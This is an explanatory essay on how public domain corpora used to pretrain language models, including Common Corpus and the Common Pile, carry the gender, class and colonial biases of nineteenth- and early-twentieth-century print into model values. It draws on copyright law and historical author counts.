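# Whose views public domain text carries, and what models trained on it learn from them

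## What public domain text is and why models are trained on it

Public domain text is text that copyright no longer covers, or never did. Anyone may copy it, republish it or train a computer system on it without asking permission. Much of it is old print, such as novels, newspapers, sermons, law reports and school readers. In recent years it has also been used to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of writing. A model that learns from old print picks up its opinions as well as its spelling, and the people whose opinions were printed were never a representative sample of the people alive at the time.

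A corpus is the collection of text a model learns from. Developers measure it in tokens, the units a model reads, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in the corpus. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the stage where a model acquires both the structure of language and broad knowledge of the world. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training then tunes it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Model values are the moral and political judgements a model gives when asked for them or when completing a sentence such as "A married woman ought to". The term does not imply that the model believes anything.

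### Where the line falls

In the United States, copyright in a book published before 1978 lasts at most 95 years from publication. The term runs to the end of the calendar year, so a whole year's books enter the public domain every 1 January. According to LLRX's *January 1, 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025), works from 1930 entered the public domain at the start of 2026, including William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* and Agatha Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage*. Books published before 1931 are therefore in the public domain in 2026, and those from 1931 follow in January 2027.

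Other cutoff dates appear in the literature, and most were correct when written. "Pre-1930" was correct during 2025. Kandpal and colleagues, who gathered their data in late 2024, give 1929. In legal writing from before 2019, the cutoff is 1923, where it stayed for two decades. In 1998 Congress added twenty years to the term of works still in copyright, so no more works aged out of copyright until January 2019. Books published in 1930 were originally due to enter the public domain in 1986.

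In many other countries, copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so a book can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. Christie's 1930 novel is in the public domain in the United States, but because she died in 1976, it stays under copyright in Britain until the end of 2046. George Orwell died in 1950, so *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has been in the public domain in Britain since 2021, but it won't be in the United States until 2045.

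Life-plus-70 is also much harder to apply to a million books, since it requires each author's name and date of death. For *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) matched authors against Wikidata, a free database of facts. Where that failed, and for newspapers, which have many authors, they used a crude rule of, in effect, 140 years, which set the cutoff at 1884. Their Spanish books, Dutch books and periodicals, and several other European sets end in that year. A corpus from a European library can therefore end 47 years before an American one, and those years include the First World War, the Russian Revolution and most of the early national laws that gave women the vote.

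### Free text that is not old

Text can be in the public domain for reasons other than age. Anything US federal employees write as part of their job is never copyrighted, so a regulation issued last week is in the public domain, just as *Moby-Dick* is. American patents and court opinions are too. Owners can also give up their rights, as happened with the chat logs of the Ubuntu software community, which run from 2004 to the present decade.

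American works from before 1964 got an initial copyright term of 28 years, and the owner had to renew the copyright to extend it. Works that nobody renewed fell into the public domain decades early. In principle, these include a good deal of writing from the 1930s to the early 1960s, but the copyright records are fragmentary, and anyone who wrongly assumes a work has lapsed risks a lawsuit. Langlais and colleagues left such works out, citing a lack of legal expertise.

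Openly licensed text, unlike public domain text, is still in copyright, but the owner has given everyone permission in advance to use it. Wikipedia, many scientific papers and most open-source code work this way. Kandpal and colleagues accept only licences that allow any use, so they reject those that forbid commercial use or altered versions. About half of the text they collected dates from 2020 or later.

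Choosing only public domain text is a different decision from choosing only old text. The KL3M corpus consists almost entirely of government documents, so it avoids most copyright trouble but contains hardly any Victorian opinion. A developer who pretrains only on nineteenth-century newspapers has chosen them for their age, and they are also free of copyright.

### Why anyone trains on it

The most common reason for training on public domain text is legal. US courts can award statutory damages without proof of loss, up to $150,000 per infringed work according to the Authors Alliance, a US group that represents authors, and a training corpus can contain millions of works. Developers who train on copyrighted books also usually can't share the corpus. A takedown demand forced Books3, a set of books used to train many models, off the internet, and outsiders could no longer properly repeat the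 experiments that relied on it. For researchers who want to publish everything, including their training data, text that is free to share is almost the only option.

Historians and literary scholars have a different use for public domain text. They want to query a historical model, also called a vintage model, which is pretrained only on text from before a set date, about the habits of thought in that text. Langlais and colleagues record a year for each document where they know it, so a researcher can train only on documents from before 1850, for example.

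The last motive is testing. When a present-day model solves a problem, it is hard to rule out that the answer was in its training data, a fault researchers call contamination. A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier cannot have had computer programs in its training data. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) lists what the makers of one such model, talkie, hope to test: how well talkie predicts later events, whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, and whether talkie can learn to program from a few examples.

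The old opinions affect these groups differently. Historians study them, so a "corrected" corpus would be spoiled for their purposes. For testers, the opinions hardly matter. They are a problem only for developers who wanted a useful modern assistant and chose old books because they were legally safe.

### The main collections

Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, released 983,004 volumes from Harvard Library, which Google had begun scanning in 2006. The volumes contain 242 billion tokens, nearly all from old print. About 60% of the full scanned collection is dated between 1820 and 1920, and the share rises to 89% if the third of volumes without a usable date are excluded. About 44% of the tokens are in English, 17% in German and 14% in French. Some of the volumes are in the public domain only in the United States.

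Common Corpus is about eight times larger, at two trillion tokens. Its makers, most of them at the French company Pleias, put the heritage books and newspapers into a part called Open Culture, which holds 886 billion tokens, or 44% of the total. Much of Open Culture is newspapers, with nearly 200 billion tokens in the main American set and another 111 billion in the main French one. The rest of Common Corpus is government and legal text, science, code and web pages. Public domain text can also be very different from old books. Common Corpus has more than 250 billion tokens of it outside Open Culture, and American patent office documents alone could account for most of that.

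The Common Pile is the largest of the three by file size and has the least old print. Its 30 sources total about 7,560 gigabytes, and the four sources of public domain books account for 244 of those, or 3%. Cleaning removed most of the computer code, which raised the books' share to 7%. Kandpal and colleagues then trained a small model on each of the larger sources, scored it on tests of knowledge and common sense, and set each source's weight partly by the result. Most sources were used six times in training, while the books from Project Gutenberg and the pre-1929 scans were used once, and only a quarter of the Library of Congress and natural history books were used at all. Old books ended up as 2% of the training text (somewhat more if one counts old patents and court reports). Reweighting means training on some documents more often and others less often than their share of the corpus implies.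 Its purpose here was to improve test scores, and it reduced the share of Victorian opinion as a side effect.

A developer could claim to avoid unlicensed text by training a model on either Institutional Books alone or the Common Pile, even though old print makes up almost all of the first and almost none of the second.

### Levendowski's argument

The idea that copyright might shape a model's prejudices is older than these collections. In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski (2018) starts by noting that AI systems need a great deal of human-made material, most of it in copyright. Large firms can get it. Facebook had its users' posts and photographs, Google had licences from news agencies, and IBM bought companies for their data. A newcomer has none of these sources and faces ruinous damages for copying without permission,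 so it uses material that is easy to get and unlikely to bring a lawsuit, which Levendowski calls "biased, low-friction data".

Her main example is the Enron emails, 1.6 million messages that a federal regulator put online in 2003 after the energy company collapsed in a fraud investigation. They became a standard training set because real email is otherwise hard to get, not because anyone thought Enron's staff were typical writers. She treats public domain books as a more respectable example of the same problem. She writes that the canon before 1923 was "wealthier, whiter, and more Western" than today's. A system trained only on those books would learn "queer" as a word for something odd or as an insult, and would have no record of gay people reclaiming it. She also includes Wikipedia, which is modern and openly licensed, but a 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women (a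 later estimate put the figure at 16%).

Levendowski's remedy is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the owner's market. She argues that training uses works for a new purpose, treats them as facts about how people write, needs them whole, and does not replace them in the market. If she is right, developers can legally add copyrighted writing by people whom the free sources leave out to their training data.

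Michael Carroll, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell in 2019, agreed with its conclusion but found parts of the reasoning thin. He pointed out that the second factor traditionally concerns how much creative expression the copied work contains, and that Levendowski counts her best point twice by making it about the copier's purpose. He also asked how much of the copied material an outside investigator could publish, and thought Levendowski should have said more about the licences firms had already bought, which suggest a market that copying might harm. Carroll also cited a stronger objection from another legal scholar, Benjamin Sobel, who argued that the fourth factor should count against a system that learns from creative works in order to produce competing ones. Carroll was not persuaded, but the objection has more force against today's models, which write fiction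 and journalism on request, than against the word-association tools Levendowski was considering.

Levendowski's footnotes contain two further difficulties. Voice assistants with access to modern text still could not answer basic questions about menstruation or sexual assault, so access to better sources does not guarantee that a developer will use them well. Some critics writing about face recognition also doubt that Black people gain anything when firms collect more data about them to improve systems that others control.

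Training on the public web, copyrighted or not, and facing the lawsuits became standard practice, as Kandpal and colleagues observe, and large developers did not limit themselves to old books. Levendowski's account now best fits developers who are cautious, small or committed to releasing their data. Even they can now find low-risk text that isn't old, but its coverage is still uneven. The Common Pile is strong on science and scholarship and weak on personal blogs, hobbies and sport, roughly as her theory would predict.

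### Two causes that look alike

Levendowski criticizes old books for leaving out people who were "never recorded or rarely published" and for reflecting the prejudices of their time. These are different faults, though either can lead a model to produce the same sentence.

In a hypothetical country in 1890, 60% of adults oppose women's suffrage, but 80% of the printed pages on the subject argue against it. A model trained on those pages will lean heavily against it too. Most of that lean is a period effect, meaning that the view is in the corpus because most people held it at the time. A perfect sample of the population would also contain it. The rest is a selection effect, because editors, clergymen and members of parliament filled more pages than mill hands and housemaids, and libraries kept and scanned only some of those pages. Print could instead overrepresent support for suffrage, since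 campaigners published a great deal and people content with the status quo had less reason to.

Giving more weight to neglected writers from 1890 can reduce a selection effect if their work was published. But this only brings the corpus closer to the opinion of 1890, which in this example was still against women's suffrage. To get a model whose output assumes women should have the vote, a developer has to add text from outside the period or tune the model afterwards.

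The two are hard to separate in a real corpus because scientific opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so there are no earlier surveys to compare with the newspapers. Censuses do record who was alive, and library catalogues record, with gaps, who wrote the books.

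## Counts of authors by gender and class

A library catalogue lists a name, a title and a date, but rarely the author's sex and almost never the father's occupation, so anyone counting authors by gender or class has to add that information. Some researchers use a program to infer gender from the first names in many thousands of catalogue records. Others look up a few hundred writers in biographical dictionaries, which also works for class but favours writers famous enough to have an entry.

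### Women's share of fiction

Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, used the first method on 104,000 works, nearly all from 1780 to 2007. Most came from HathiTrust, a digital library of books scanned from academic libraries. The share of titles written by women fell from roughly half around 1850 to roughly a quarter by 1950.

University libraries don't buy everything, and librarians who thought women's novels trivial could have produced the same decline by not buying them. To test this, Underwood and colleagues drew a second sample from *Publishers Weekly*, an American trade magazine that has recorded new books since 1873. They took four separate years and judged each author's gender by hand. HathiTrust held only 56% of the fiction in this sample, yet women's share fell in the sample too, if anything more steeply. The samples are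 small and the margins of error wide, but library buying does not seem to explain the overall decline. It may explain smaller changes, such as a suspicious drop at 1923.

Magazine fiction followed a similar course. The Common Reader's *Gender parity in fiction writing* quotes figures that the literary scholar Dan Sinykin gathered on more than 289,000 stories published in 211 literary magazines between 1841 and 2026. Women published more stories than men in the mid-nineteenth century, but their share fell quickly between the 1880s and the 1900s and stayed near 20% from the 1910s to the 1970s. Sinykin's data include pulp magazines, which academic libraries largely ignored.

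A collection of English-language novels from the 1850s contains about as many by women as by men, so old print is not always mostly by men. The balance also depends on the cutoff date. Public domain fiction up to 1930 includes the decades near parity and much of the later decline in women's share, but not the low point in the middle of the twentieth century. English fiction up to 1884, the cutoff that the makers of Common Corpus used for many European books, would be even closer to parity.

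Women's share before 1850 is less certain. The standard book on the subject, *Edging Women Out* (1989), by the sociologist Gaye Tuchman with Nina Fortin, says that "at least half" of English novelists before 1840 were women, though Publishers Weekly's review of it says "most". Even "at least half" looks slightly high for 1838, the most recent year for which an exhaustive bibliography exists. In that year, 81 people published new fiction in Britain, and 31 of the 77 whose sex is known were women, or 40%. Those women wrote a median of six novels over their careers, compared with three for the men, so women's share of novels may have been higher than their share of authors.

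In *Victorian women writers and the prestige of the novel* (2010), Tuchman and Fortin explain the later decline by prestige. They argue that novel-writing had low status early in the century, and that men moved in once it brought money and respect. Their main evidence comes from the archive of Macmillan, a London publisher, where they traced what happened to the manuscripts that men and women submitted between November 1866 and December 1887. These records are unusually valuable because library catalogues don't include rejected manuscripts and every other count of novelists starts from published books, but they cover only one firm over 21 years. The book also covers contracts and reviews; the chapter list from Routledge, which reissued it, includes "How Women Wrote More for Less" and "The Critical Double Standard".

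Ellen Miller Casey, however, read late-nineteenth-century reviews in *The Athenaeum*, a leading literary weekly, and found little evidence that men were steadily pushing women out. Underwood and colleagues leave that dispute open. They find the prestige explanation plausible up to about 1940, along with the more cheerful explanation that other intellectual careers were opening and drawing women away from the novel. If men pushed women out, the women's writing is missing from a corpus, but if women moved to history, science or journalism, some of their writing is there under another heading.

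Contemporaries were wrong about the direction of change. In 1905, after women's share had been falling for decades, the *Times* ran the headline "Is woman crowding out man in the field of fiction?" History News Network's *The Literary Battle of the Sexes, 1907-Style* recounts the replies. The bookseller Simon Brentano asked whether any woman could have written *Huckleberry Finn*, and the publisher George H. Putnam called the newspaper's question absurd.

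### Women as characters

Underwood and colleagues also measured how much space female characters get in novels. Their software, BookNLP, finds the named characters in a book, groups variants such as "Elizabeth" and "Elizabeth Bennet", and collects the verbs each character is the subject of, the adjectives that describe them, and the things they possess. They then divided the number of these words attached to women by the number attached to women and men combined. The count leaves out dialogue and first-person narrators. The software misses about one woman in six and one man in seven, but its accuracy is fairly stable over time, which matters more for measuring a trend.

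The share of description that novels give to women shrank from the middle of the nineteenth century to the early 1960s, partly because of a decline in women writers. Women get between a quarter and a third of the description in novels by men, while the division is much closer to equal in novels by women, and this gap hardly changed in two hundred years. But women also became slightly less prominent in novels by women, so the decline in women writers can't be the whole explanation.

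A rough calculation shows how much authors' gender alone could affect theNovel space given to women characters. Suppose women characters get 30% of the description in men's novels and 48% in women's novels (illustrative figures, chosen to fit the ranges above). If women write half of the novels, women characters get 39% of the description overall. If women write a quarter, the figure is 34.5%. Halving women's share of the novels lowers the figure by only 4.5 points, and a developer who doubled that share again by reweighting would raise it by only the same amount.

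Novelists have also described men and women in different words, though the difference has narrowed since the mid-nineteenth century. Underwood and colleagues took 1,600 characters at a time, half men and half women, and removed names and words that gave gender away, such as "girlhood". They then trained a statistical model to guess each character's gender from the remaining words, about 54 per character. The model was right about 76% of the time for mid-nineteenth-century characters and about 66% for early twenty-first-century ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. In early nineteenth-century novels, men are described as having houses and women as having rooms within them, and words like "heart" and "mind" are used more for women than for men.

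Fiction divided the sexes most sharply in the decades with the most women novelists. Women's novels did so a little less than men's. On average, the model's guesses about characters' gender were 2.5% less accurate for characters created by women. Most of the division reflects the period rather than the author's gender, so a set of Victorian authors balanced between men and women would still transmit it.

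### All books, and why non-fiction differs

*The Welfare Effect of Gender-Inclusive Intellectual Property Creation* (2023), by the economist Joel Waldfogel, counts books of every kind in the Library of Congress catalogue and matches authors' first names against official lists of names by sex. Names used by both sexes count in proportion, so if 80% of the people with a name are women, the book adds 0.8 to the women's total. By this method, women wrote about 10% of the library's nineteenth-century books, and their share had reached only 18% by 1960. By the time of the article's final version, *The Welfare Effects of Gender-Inclusive Intellectual Property Creation* (2025), women were publishing more than half of new books.

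The 10% figure is probably too low. Waldfogel divides by all books, including those whose authors he cannot identify as male or female, so an anonymous novel counts as not written by a woman. Among the library's books from 1960 to 2016, 71% of records have a first name and 76% of those names match his lists, so little more than half the records yield a gender. If the older records are equally incomplete, and women are as common among the unidentified authors as among the others, the nineteenth-century share would be about 19%. This is only a guess, since the older records could be more or less complete. The library's choice of what to keep may also skew the figure, but no reasonable correction would bring it near one half.

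Women could have written half of the fiction but only a tenth of all titles, because fiction was a small part of what publishers issued. Simon Eliot, a historian of publishing, found that it made up about 16% of British titles between 1814 and 1846 and 23% in the 1870s. If women wrote 45% of the fiction and nothing else, they would have written between 7% and 10% of all titles. The comparison is approximate because it mixes British lists with an American library, but it suggests that a large part of women's published work in the nineteenth century was fiction.

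Books outside fiction included sermons, law, medicine, scholarship and official reports, and most came from professions that barred women or admitted very few. The Church of England did not ordain women, they could not practise law in England until after an Act of 1919, and Oxford did not grant them degrees until 1920. They could write novels at home without any qualification. As other work opened to women, their share of books outside fiction rose steeply, pausing in the mid-twentieth century, even while their share of novels was falling. Underwood and colleagues find that the two shares moved together only after about 1940.

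The headline figures understate how much this difference affects model values. Novelists mostly show how people behave, while clergymen, lawyers and essayists, who wrote in the genres where women were scarcest, argue outright about whether wives should own property or women should vote. A model trained on equal numbers of novels by men and women, plus the usual share of non-fiction, would still get most of its explicit moral argument from men.

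### Pseudonyms and missing names

In 1838, women were more likely than men to publish under their legal names, which appeared on 22 of the women's 35 title pages and 17 of the men's 47. The other books carried a pseudonym, a formula such as "By the Author of", or no name. The pseudonyms women chose tended to indicate their sex, such as "A Lady of Rank" or "A Country Parson's Daughter". These figures run against the belief that Victorian women routinely hid behind male names or anonymity, which would mean that every count of signed books understates them. Cases like George Eliot, whose real name was Mary Ann Evans, have encouraged that belief, and a program that relies on the title page name will count her as a man.

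The distortion can be large in either direction. Women wrote 43% of these 82 books, but a researcher who counted only the books published under a legal name would estimate 56%, and one who assumed that men wrote all the others would estimate 27%. A correction based on 1838 cannot be applied to the whole century, because in a small sample of 20 titles from 1862, men used their legal names slightly more often than women did.

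Cataloguers have since identified many of the authors who hid their names, so modern library records are more complete than the title pages. But British newspapers printed their articles unsigned for most of the nineteenth century, so counts based on names leave those articles out. Newspapers also make up much of the old print in Common Corpus. The counts of novelists cover a part of old print that is better documented than the rest and has a much larger share of women among its authors.

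### The class of authors

Class is harder to count than gender because a first name does not reveal it. *Społeczna historia pisarzy angielskich* (Williams 1969), the Polish translation of a chapter from Raymond Williams's *The Long Revolution* (1961), classifies about 350 English writers born between 1470 and 1920 by their fathers' social and economic position. Williams took the names from the index of a standard introduction to English literature and most of the facts from the *Dictionary of National Biography*. His eight groups were nobility, gentry, professional men, merchants, tradesmen, farmers, craftsmen and labourers. He placed each writer in the fifty-year period in which the writer turned ten, because he thought schooling decisive.

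Of the 25 writers who turned ten between 1730 and 1780, 11 came from the families of tradesmen, farmers or craftsmen, including Robert Burns, William Blake and Thomas Paine. Among writers with known origins, 13 of the 56 who turned ten between 1780 and 1830 came from the four lower groups, as did 9 of the 53 who turned ten between 1830 and 1880. English literature thus became socially narrower during a century in which far more people learned to read. The 1830 to 1880 group produced much of the late Victorian and Edwardian writing now in the public domain. The share from the lower groups rose again, to 13 of 53, for those who turned ten between 1880 and 1930. Across the last three periods, 3 of the 162 writers had a labourer for a father.

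The authors' education also became less varied. In the final period, 32 of the 53 had been to Oxford or Cambridge, up from 25 of 53 in the period before. Williams notes that among those who turned ten between 1830 and 1880, historians and philosophers mostly came from professional families and went to a leading boarding school, then to Oxford or Cambridge, while novelists and poets had more varied backgrounds. The historians and philosophers were also less varied in gender than the novelists.

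His sample is weak because it contains the authors whom later critics thought worth discussing, and other people wrote most of what was printed in the Victorian period. In 1962 the American scholar Richard Altick published a larger count, of 1,100 British writers active between 1800 and 1935, using the *Cambridge Bibliography of English Literature*, the *Dictionary of National Biography* and similar reference works. He found that the writers came overwhelmingly from the upper and middle classes. But large reference works can be biased in the same way. Only 19% of Altick's 849 Victorian writers were women, probably about half the true proportion. Women made up 43% of the 68 named British novelists of 1838, but only 33% of those with an entry in the original *Dictionary*.

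The novelists of 1838 are a useful check here too, since they include amateurs and failures whom reference books left out. The father's occupation is known for 58 of them, and 48 of those (83%) came from the four upper groups. Williams found 77% for roughly the same generation, and the samples are too small to distinguish the two figures. Obscure novelists apparently came from no humbler families than famous ones, although the 23 whose fathers nobody has traced may have. In the general population, between 2% and 18% of people had fathers of that standing, depending on which census categories one counts.

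All ten of the 1838 novelists from poorer families were men. So the near-parity in Victorian fiction was, at least in that year, between middle-class men and middle-class women, and adding more novels by these women to a corpus would not add any writing by housemaids or mill girls.

An author's background is a weak guide to their opinions. Williams himself thought it wrong to treat writers simply as representatives of a class, because many of them moved away from the one they were born into. Gender is a weak guide too. Mary Ward, who published as Mrs Humphry Ward and was one of the best-selling novelists of her day, helped to found the Women's National Anti-Suffrage League in 1908. A low count of authors from some group shows that the group had fewer chances to put its views into print. Finding out whether those views differed from the printed ones requires separate evidence.

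### What working people wrote

Some of that evidence survives, because working people wrote a good deal. The historians John Burnett, David Vincent and David Mayall compiled a multi-volume catalogue of British working-class autobiographies in the 1980s, and scholars have used such memoirs heavily since. *The self-making of the British working class* (Guldberg, 2020) reviews one study based on them, Emma Griffin's *Bread Winner*. Griffin read almost 700 autobiographies by people born into poor families between 1830 and 1903. Women wrote a third of them, a far higher share than they wrote of nineteenth-century books in general. Guldberg cautions that the autobiographers were not entirely representative.

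These memoirs are among the best sources on Victorian working life, but developers cannot freely use a good part of them because of their date. People tend to write about their lives when they are old. In 1930, the current American public domain cutoff, the youngest of Griffin's writers were 27, and someone born in 1880 was only 50. Many of the memoirs stayed in manuscript or were published decades later.

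Radical British newspapers from the early nineteenth century are old enough to be in the public domain. From 1815 to 1836 the government charged a stamp duty of fourpence on each copy of a newspaper, which made legal papers too expensive for most workers. In the early 1830s radical publishers sold unstamped papers in defiance of the law, and the authorities jailed hundreds of sellers. The *Northern Star*, the main paper of the Chartists, who campaigned for votes for working men, sold tens of thousands of copies a week at its peak in 1839. It printed letters and reports of meetings from towns across the country, so it contains writing by people who never published a book.

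Not all cheap print was written by working-class people. Middle-class evangelicals produced vast numbers of tracts urging the poor to be thrifty, sober and obedient. A label such as "popular literature" can therefore cover both a weaver's demand for the vote and a clergyman's tract advising weavers to be content.

### The gates into print

Literacy was the first of several barriers to becoming an author, and a group could lose ground at each one. In the early 1840s about a third of bridegrooms and half of brides in England and Wales signed the marriage register with a mark instead of a name. By 1900 only about 3% of either did, though signing a name takes far less skill than writing a book. These averages also hide class differences. Crossref-it.info's *Attitudes to women as readers* points out that middle- and upper-class women were as literate as the men around them, and that the gap between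 the sexes was among the working class.

Writing a novel also took leisure. The median novelist of 1838 published a first novel at 34, and most of the men had another career, past or current. The only labourer's son in the group, Alexander Bethune, was labouring himself by the age of 14 and later went to night school. He put "Labourer" after his name on the title page. Like 27 of the 38 people who published their first fiction that year, he never published a second work of fiction.

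Unknown authors often had to cover some or all of the printing costs. Fiction was also expensive to buy. In 1838, 51 of the 87 new titles came out in two or three volumes, at prices meant for circulating libraries, which lent books to subscribers. Publishers had reason to favour books those subscribers would accept.

Publishers' readers, who judged manuscripts, were the fourth gate, and personal connections helped authors get past them. Elizabeth Gaskell sent *Mary Barton*, her novel of Manchester factory life, to several publishers without success before her friend William Howitt gave it to a publisher's reader he knew. A third of the novelists of 1838 had a close relative who also wrote books (39% of the women and 28% of the men). The last two gates were reviewing and purchase by libraries. The evidence on how reviewing affected women is contested, and library purchases seem to have had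 little effect on the overall trend in women's fiction. Nobody has done a comparable test for class.

The table shows how the losses combine. It starts with a million adults, of whom 80% are working class. **All the numbers are invented for illustration.**

| Gate | Workers who pass | Others who pass | Workers left | Others left | Workers' share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | – | – | 800,000 | 200,000 | 80% |
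| Literacy | 50% | 95% | 400,000 | 190,000 | 68% |
| Leisure to finish a book | 0.1% | 1% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| Cost of publishing | 50% | 80% | 200 | 1,520 | 12% |
| Publisher's reader | 10% | 20% | 20 | 304 | 6% |
| Reviewing | 50% | 75% | 10 | 228 | 4% |
| Library purchase | 50% | 75% | 5 | 171 | 3% |

Not all writing went through every stage. Some books got into libraries without a single review, and a letter to the *Northern Star* skipped most of the stages. But the calculation works for any set of pass rates, and it shows that the most visible prejudice need not be what reduces workers' share the most. In this example, the workers' final share would have risen from 3% to about 6% if publishers' readers had accepted their manuscripts as often as everyone else's, but to 23% if workers had been as likely as others to find time to finish a book.

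Reweighting can only act on books that passed the last stage of selection. A developer can train repeatedly on the five surviving books by workers, but the other 395 that workers finished are not in the library, and most of the people in the first row never wrote a book.

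## Counts of authors and publishers by colonial position, race and religion

Most subjects of the British Empire used languages other than English. India had about three-quarters of the Empire's people in 1901, and its presses printed mainly in Bengali, Urdu, Tamil, Marathi and other Indian languages. An English corpus leaves out nearly all of this writing, even though it was published, sold and kept in libraries. Anyone building such a corpus can at least look for poems published by Manchester mill hands, who wrote in English.

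### Counting books in British India

Jesuit missionaries set up India's first printing press in Goa in 1556, but for more than two centuries printing hardly spread beyond a few coastal settlements. The historian Robert Darnton, writing in The New York Review of Books, puts India's total output by 1800 at fewer than 2,000 titles, including pamphlets and news sheets.

Missionaries produced much of the early print. The Baptist press at Serampore, near Calcutta, opened in 1800 and worked in at least 40 languages. Gupta (2012), in *Book history in India*, points out that the missionaries named hardly any of the local people who translated, printed and bound the books in their reports. A count by named author would therefore credit the missionaries with nearly all of this work.

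James Long, an Anglican priest who lived in Calcutta from 1840 to 1872, made the first systematic counts of Bengali books. The city had few regular shops for them, and several hundred hawkers sold them in the streets, so Long visited nearly all the presses himself. In 1855 he listed 1,400 Bengali books and pamphlets from the previous sixty years and named 515 people who had written, edited or translated Bengali works. Two years later he found 46 presses in one district of Calcutta. Long remarked that someone could live in the city for twenty years and "scarcely know that any Bengali books are printed by Bengalis themselves". Another missionary, John Murdoch, copied his method in Madras and in 1865 listed 1,755 works in Tamil, including newspapers and periodicals.

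Official records replaced these private lists after 1867, when a new law required publishers to register every book in British India. Darnton estimates that the resulting catalogues cover about 200,000 titles from 1868 to 1905, or roughly 5,300 a year. Publishers had good reason to comply, because registration cost two rupees and secured the copyright, while publishing an unregistered book could lead to two years in prison.

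Scholars disagree about the purpose of the law. Darnton places it among British attempts to restore order after the rebellion of 1857. The literary scholar Priya Joshi, in *In Another Country* (2002), thinks it came too late for that, and attributes it to librarians in London who wanted help acquiring Indian books.

Joshi used the same catalogues to compare the three main provinces. Between 1868 and 1885 the number of titles registered each year rose by almost 140% in Bengal, by more than 80% in Madras and by over 340% in Bombay. The highest annual total in any of the three was 2,425 titles, in Bengal in 1888. More than half of the output was educational. About a third of book titles were literature, mostly poetry. The 200,000 titles therefore include many schoolbooks, which a developer looking for moral and political opinion might not want.

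Indian print was no more representative of Indians than British print was of the British. In the 1881 census, 6.6% of men and 0.3% of women were fully literate. Many people who could not read heard books read aloud in workplaces, bazaars and the women's quarters of houses. Long estimated the audience for these readings in Bengal in 1857 at about two million. But hearing books did not give these people a way to publish their own. If a developer added every surviving Bengali book to a corpus, the added text would come overwhelmingly from educated men.

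### What Indians bought, borrowed and wrote

Between 1850 and 1900, about 95% of the print that India imported came from Britain, helped by a 3% duty on print from anywhere else. The value of British exports of books and other printed matter to India more than doubled, from £148,563 in 1850 to £313,772 in 1863–64. These figures leave out print produced in India, so they don't show that Indians read mostly British books.

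Loan records from Calcutta show that a library's holdings can differ from what its members borrow. The Bagbazar Reading Library, which Indian residents had set up for themselves, reported in 1902 that 2,290 of its 5,403 books (42%) were in English. Its members borrowed English books 748 times and Bengali books 7,118 times, so English made up less than 10% of loans. Scanning the whole collection would therefore produce a much higher share of English books than its members borrowed. At the older Calcutta Public Library, where most subscribers were European, nearly all the fiction borrowed was in English.

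Indians read British novels with enthusiasm, but English was one of the last Indian languages in which they wrote novels. Bankim Chandra Chatterjee was the most widely translated Indian novelist of his time, and his first novel, *Rajmohan's Wife*, was in English. A periodical serialised it in 1864, but readers disliked it, and no publisher issued it as a book in his lifetime. He wrote all his later novels in Bengali. An English corpus may contain some of them in translation, but only those that a translator chose and a publisher thought English readers would buy.

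In 1861 Long stood trial for libel in Calcutta because he had arranged the publication of an English version of *Nil-darpan*, Dinabandhu Mitra's Bengali play attacking indigo planters. The court fined him and sent him to prison for a month. The case was about the English version, which the planters and their friends in Britain could read.

### English descriptions of Indian books

Officials, soldiers, missionaries, travellers and their wives published many books in English about India, and much of this writing is now in the public domain. Some of these writers judged Indian works that they could not read. The politician Thomas Macaulay wrote in an 1835 memorandum that one shelf of a good European library was worth all the literature of India and Arabia, though he admitted in it that he knew neither Sanskrit nor Arabic. The memorandum helped to make English the language of higher education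 in India.

The official catalogues contain thousands of such judgements by people who could read the books. From 1871 the printed form had a column for remarks, which librarians used to tell the government what each book was about. One dismissed a Bengali book called *Waves of Meditation* as "incoherent and unintelligible", and another called a Hindu mythological tale "the filthiest poetical effusion imaginable". The catalogues were confidential at the time. If a library scans them and a developer trains a model on the result, the model will learn the librarian's opinion of the tale even if the tale itself is not in the training data. Long's 1855 list, written in English, describes the erotic books in it as "beastly". It could already have the same effect on a smaller scale, since The Online Books Page's *More about James Long* links to page images of it at HathiTrust.

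Indians compiled the Bengal catalogue after 1879. Darnton finds these librarians less preoccupied with sex than their predecessors and more concerned with correct language, but still scornful of cheap popular books and quick to notice disloyalty. Chunder Nath Bose, the first of them, complained that one work seemed meant to stir up "a strong hatred for English rule". A developer who selected writing by Indian authors to get Indian opinion would collect Bose's remarks along with the books he complained about.

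Sometimes an official summary concealed a book's politics. The summary of Bankim's *Anandamath* (1882), which contained the song that nationalists later took as their anthem, ended with the rebels recognising the "necessity and wholesomeness of the English regime in India". Joshi calls that description only partly true, and suspects the compiler may have been shielding the novelist. Until 1905 the government did little with what it learned about books. After its partition of Bengal that year set off mass protests, it began raiding bookshops and arresting authors, publishers and printers.

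The Indian case also shows that whether a lean is a period effect depends on whose opinions one counts. Suppose that in an English corpus from 1900, 80% of the pages about British rule in India present it as good for Indians (an invented figure). If most people in Britain agreed, the lean is mainly a period effect when measured against Britain's population. Measured against the whole Empire's population, it could be mainly a selection effect, because people in Britain were only about a tenth of the total. Nobody surveyed the rest, and sales of British novels are a poor substitute for a survey, since the regions around Calcutta and Bombay, where most imported books landed, also produced the strongest opposition to British rule.

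### Mission presses in southern Africa

In southern Africa, missionaries owned most of the early presses that printed in African languages, so an African writer usually needed their approval to publish. One of the most important presses, at the Scottish mission of Lovedale in the eastern Cape, published a newspaper in Xhosa. John Tengo Jabavu edited it in the early 1880s but had little freedom to write about politics. In 1884 he left to start his own paper, *Imvo Zabantsundu*, with money from white sympathisers. It appeared in Xhosa and English, so an English corpus could include part of it.

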